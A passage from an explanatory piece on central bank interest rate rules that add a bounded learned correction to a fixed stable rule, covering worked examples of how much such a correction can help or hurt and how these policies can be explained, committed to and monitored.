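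Interest rate = fixed rule + learned correction, with the correction between −c and c

The researcher first chooses a rule that is stable in every economy under consideration, then sets c, the limit on the correction's size, and trains only the correction. In the two-economy example, if c is half a point, the correction can change next quarter's inflation by at most 0.2 points. With a response of 2 in the rule, even the most harmful possible correction every quarter would add at most half a point to the deviation in either economy, whatever the network learned.

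A correction limited to half a point can't make up for a bad rule. With a response of 0.5 in the second economy, any deviation above one point grows faster than the correction can reduce it. A tight limit also restricts how much the correction can help. The correction could instead change the response itself, to anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5. The variance would then fall from 1.56 to 1.19 if the correction always moved the response towards the right value, and rise to 2.78 if it always moved it the wrong way. The correction would therefore lower the variance on average only if it moved the response the right way more than about three quarters of the time.

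Engineers also combine learning with conventional controllers, partly because learning from scratch becomes harder when the simulator keeps changing. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025) describes this problem and uses a controller based on a model of the machine to assist the learner. Dubey and colleagues plan to start training on examples generated by randomly varied Taylor-style rules, and they limit how far the language model can move its policy instrument. Neither design is quite a fixed rule with a bounded correction, and no one has yet published a test of that approach on monetary policy.

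### Explaining the policy and keeping to it

Randomised parameters, rival models and worst-case objectives affect how researchers choose a policy's parameters, but don't require the policy to be a neural network. A central bank could use any of them to choose the coefficients of a linear rule and publish the result as a formula. Deák and colleagues restrict themselves to simple rules partly because these are transparent and easy to communicate.

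A worst-case rule may still be hard to defend. With inflation 5 points above target, a response of 2 means raising the rate by 10 points, when 2.5 would be enough if the economy works the way most people believe it does. If inflation then comes down, critics can say the danger never existed, and the bank can't prove otherwise.

With a memory, a policy can set different rates for the same inflation. In the same example it might raise the rate by 2.5 points or by 17.5, depending on what it has inferred. Outsiders could follow this if the bank published the probability, q, that it assigns to the second economy, together with the formula

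φ = 0.5 + 3q

which minimises next quarter's expected squared deviation. Economists could then dispute the bank's estimate of q, much as they dispute estimates of the natural rate. In a large network with a memory, no single number plays this role, and the bank could publish only the code and the rates that the policy would set in a range of scenarios.

Commitment might also change the economy the bank faces. By the logic of the Lucas critique, a bank that responds weakly until it detects a rise in *a* could cause that rise. This favours announcing a firm response in advance, provided people believe the announcement. A bank that retrains its policy could protect its credibility by reviewing the policy only on fixed dates and publishing the old and new responses side by side.

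The limited correction is the easiest of the learned designs to monitor. The bank would publish the rule and the limit, and anyone could check each quarter whether the interest rate was within half a percentage point of the rule's rate, even if nobody could explain the correction.
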